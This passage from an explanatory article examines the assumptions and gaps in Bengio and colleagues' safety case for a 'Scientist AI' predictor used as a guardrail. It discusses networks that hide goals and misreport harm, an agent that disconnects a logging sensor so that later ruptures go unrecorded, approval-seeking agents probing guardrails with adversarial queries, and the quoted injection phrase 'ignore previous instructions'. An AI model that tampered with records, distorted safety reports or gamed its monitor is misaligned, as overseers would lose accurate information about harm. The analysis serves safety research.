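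The safety argument therefore doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It doesn't cover misuse either, since a saboteur can use an accurate estimate of the pressure that would burst the tank. Because it measures danger under the posterior, it can also miss hazards that the data don't reveal. If nothing in the data suggests that a relief valve can stick, a network that relies on the valve counts as safe.

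Adversarial queries, agents built on the predictor and groups of interacting predictors are also outside its scope. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to have some resistance to instructions hidden in documents, because it would record "ignore previous instructions" as something a source said. They leave attacks on the training data, or on the program that sorts it, to later work.

In its press release, LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The same release quotes LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calling the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorem supports that use less strongly than the quotation suggests, because an agent seeking approval may send the guardrail the kind of adversarial queries that the theorem doesn't cover.

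### Could a goal-seeking network arise anyway?

Becoming a goal-seeker might be the best way for a network to predict well, even if training never rewards it for its effects on the world. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to choose actions for their consequences, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objects that people build predictors by fitting models to past observations and then extrapolating. That describes what training rewards, but it doesn't settle what mechanism inside the network does the fitting.

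Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. A goal-seeker inside the network would still have to underestimate harm on many related questions, and they argue that such patterns of error are rare at every level of loss. The loss also penalises each departure from the posterior.

But the penalty could be very small. If 1% of the training questions concern safety and the network misreports one in 10,000 of those, it misreports only one training question in a million. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which raises the penalty, but a network that misreports rarely enough could still have a low loss. The reply therefore depends mainly on how rare such networks are. If the critics are right, and the goals are harmful, dangerous networks would be common in the low-loss bands and R_shell would be large. Nobody has measured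 R_shell for a realistic network.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

A forecast can have more than one right answer if people act on it. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an election in which voters trust the AI so much that they elect whichever candidate it predicts will win. At the plant, suppose the operators shut the line down with probability 0.9 if the system announces a shutdown probability of at least 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Announcing either 0.9 or 0.1 would then be accurate, so whoever chooses between them also decides whether the line will probably stop.

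Bengio and colleagues want the program around the network, not the network, to choose between announcing 0.9 and 0.1. It would choose by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the number with the lower predicted risk of harm. As with the contrary operator, the network only predicts what would follow from each possible announcement. When training involves announced forecasts and their effects, no learning signal may pass back through the announcement to the network.

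This reply moves the choice to where people can see it. The whole system still influences the outcome, but Bengio and colleagues accept this as long as the criteria are explicit. A rule that picks the safer announcement is also only as reliable as the network's own estimates of harm.

### When the network knows more than it says

A network may have to represent the crack internally to predict the gauge well, but when asked about the weld, it might still repeat the shift reports. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. The goal is to get a model to report what it has worked out, not just what people would say. Developers can't simply train a model to report what it actually believes, because they have no labels for those beliefs. A co-author who introduced the oracle paper online agreed that reliable harm estimates would probably require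 progress on this problem.

Bengio and colleagues say their design solves part of this problem. The system's hidden variables are statements in ordinary language, so a user can ask directly whether "the weld has a hairline crack" is true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier work on the problem assumed the hidden variables had no names, which leaves researchers unsure where in the network to look.

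The design also discourages some false reports. After one night's drop, the posterior probability is 0.362 for a crack and about 0.29 for another drop tomorrow. Suppose the network reports only 0.05 for the crack and moves the difference to the sound weld. The chance of another drop should then be about 0.14. If the network still forecasts 0.29, the forecast is inconsistent with its report, and training can penalise the inconsistency. If it lowers the forecast to 0.14, it predicts the readings less well.

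This check works only if training includes the related questions and the false report affects something in the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that an optimiser hidden in its weights might give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They say their theorem doesn't need a full solution to these problems, because dangerous distortions would still have to form a rare, coordinated pattern. The argument therefore depends again on the size of R_shell.

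### Harm and the record of harm

Even the exact posterior can't distinguish a theory about real harm from one about recorded harm while the records are accurate. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the plausible set to keep both theories, so that a guardrail can block a first act of tampering with the records.

Suppose that the theory about real ruptures has a posterior of 0.2 and the theory about log entries has 0.8, perhaps because the second was easier to describe. The agent proposes to disconnect the sensor that feeds the log. Under the theory about real ruptures, which also counts tampering as harm, the probability of harm is 1. Under the theory about log entries, it is 0. The average weighted by the posterior is 0.2, so a guardrail that uses this average with a threshold of 0.25 allows the action. A guardrail that takes the worst case over the plausible set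 blocks it for any α up to 0.2, because both theories are then in the set.

If the agent disconnects the sensor anyway and the tank later ruptures, the log has no entry. Suppose the theory about real ruptures gives a missing entry a probability of 0.001, and the theory about log entries gives it 1. The odds of the first theory against the second fall from 1:4 to 1:4,000, which removes the first from the plausible set when α is 0.004. The guardrail then assigns no risk to any action while the sensor is disconnected. The proof that the true theory keeps its weight doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the theory that generates the data, which is now the theory about log entries.

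The guardrail therefore has to stop the first act of tampering, which it can do only if several conditions hold. The recording must have worked until then, and α must be small enough to keep the theory about real ruptures in the plausible set. That theory must count tampering as harm, and it must also classify the proposed action as tampering, although the data contain no earlier case. Disconnecting a sensor is easy to classify as tampering, but persuading a clerk to leave out an entry might not be. The system must also compute the plausible set accurately enough to include the one theory that predicts harm.

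A better theory would account for the possibility that the log fails. It would predict missing entries once the sensor is disconnected, so a rupture without an entry wouldn't count against it. The 2026 design allows for such a theory by keeping "the log shows no rupture" separate from "the tank did not rupture". Other evidence, such as a pressure reading of zero or a photograph of torn steel, could then show that a rupture had occurred. But the network must have learned that "the tank ruptured" describes the tank and not the records about it. If every available record passes through the same faulty log, the network can't learn this difference from the data.
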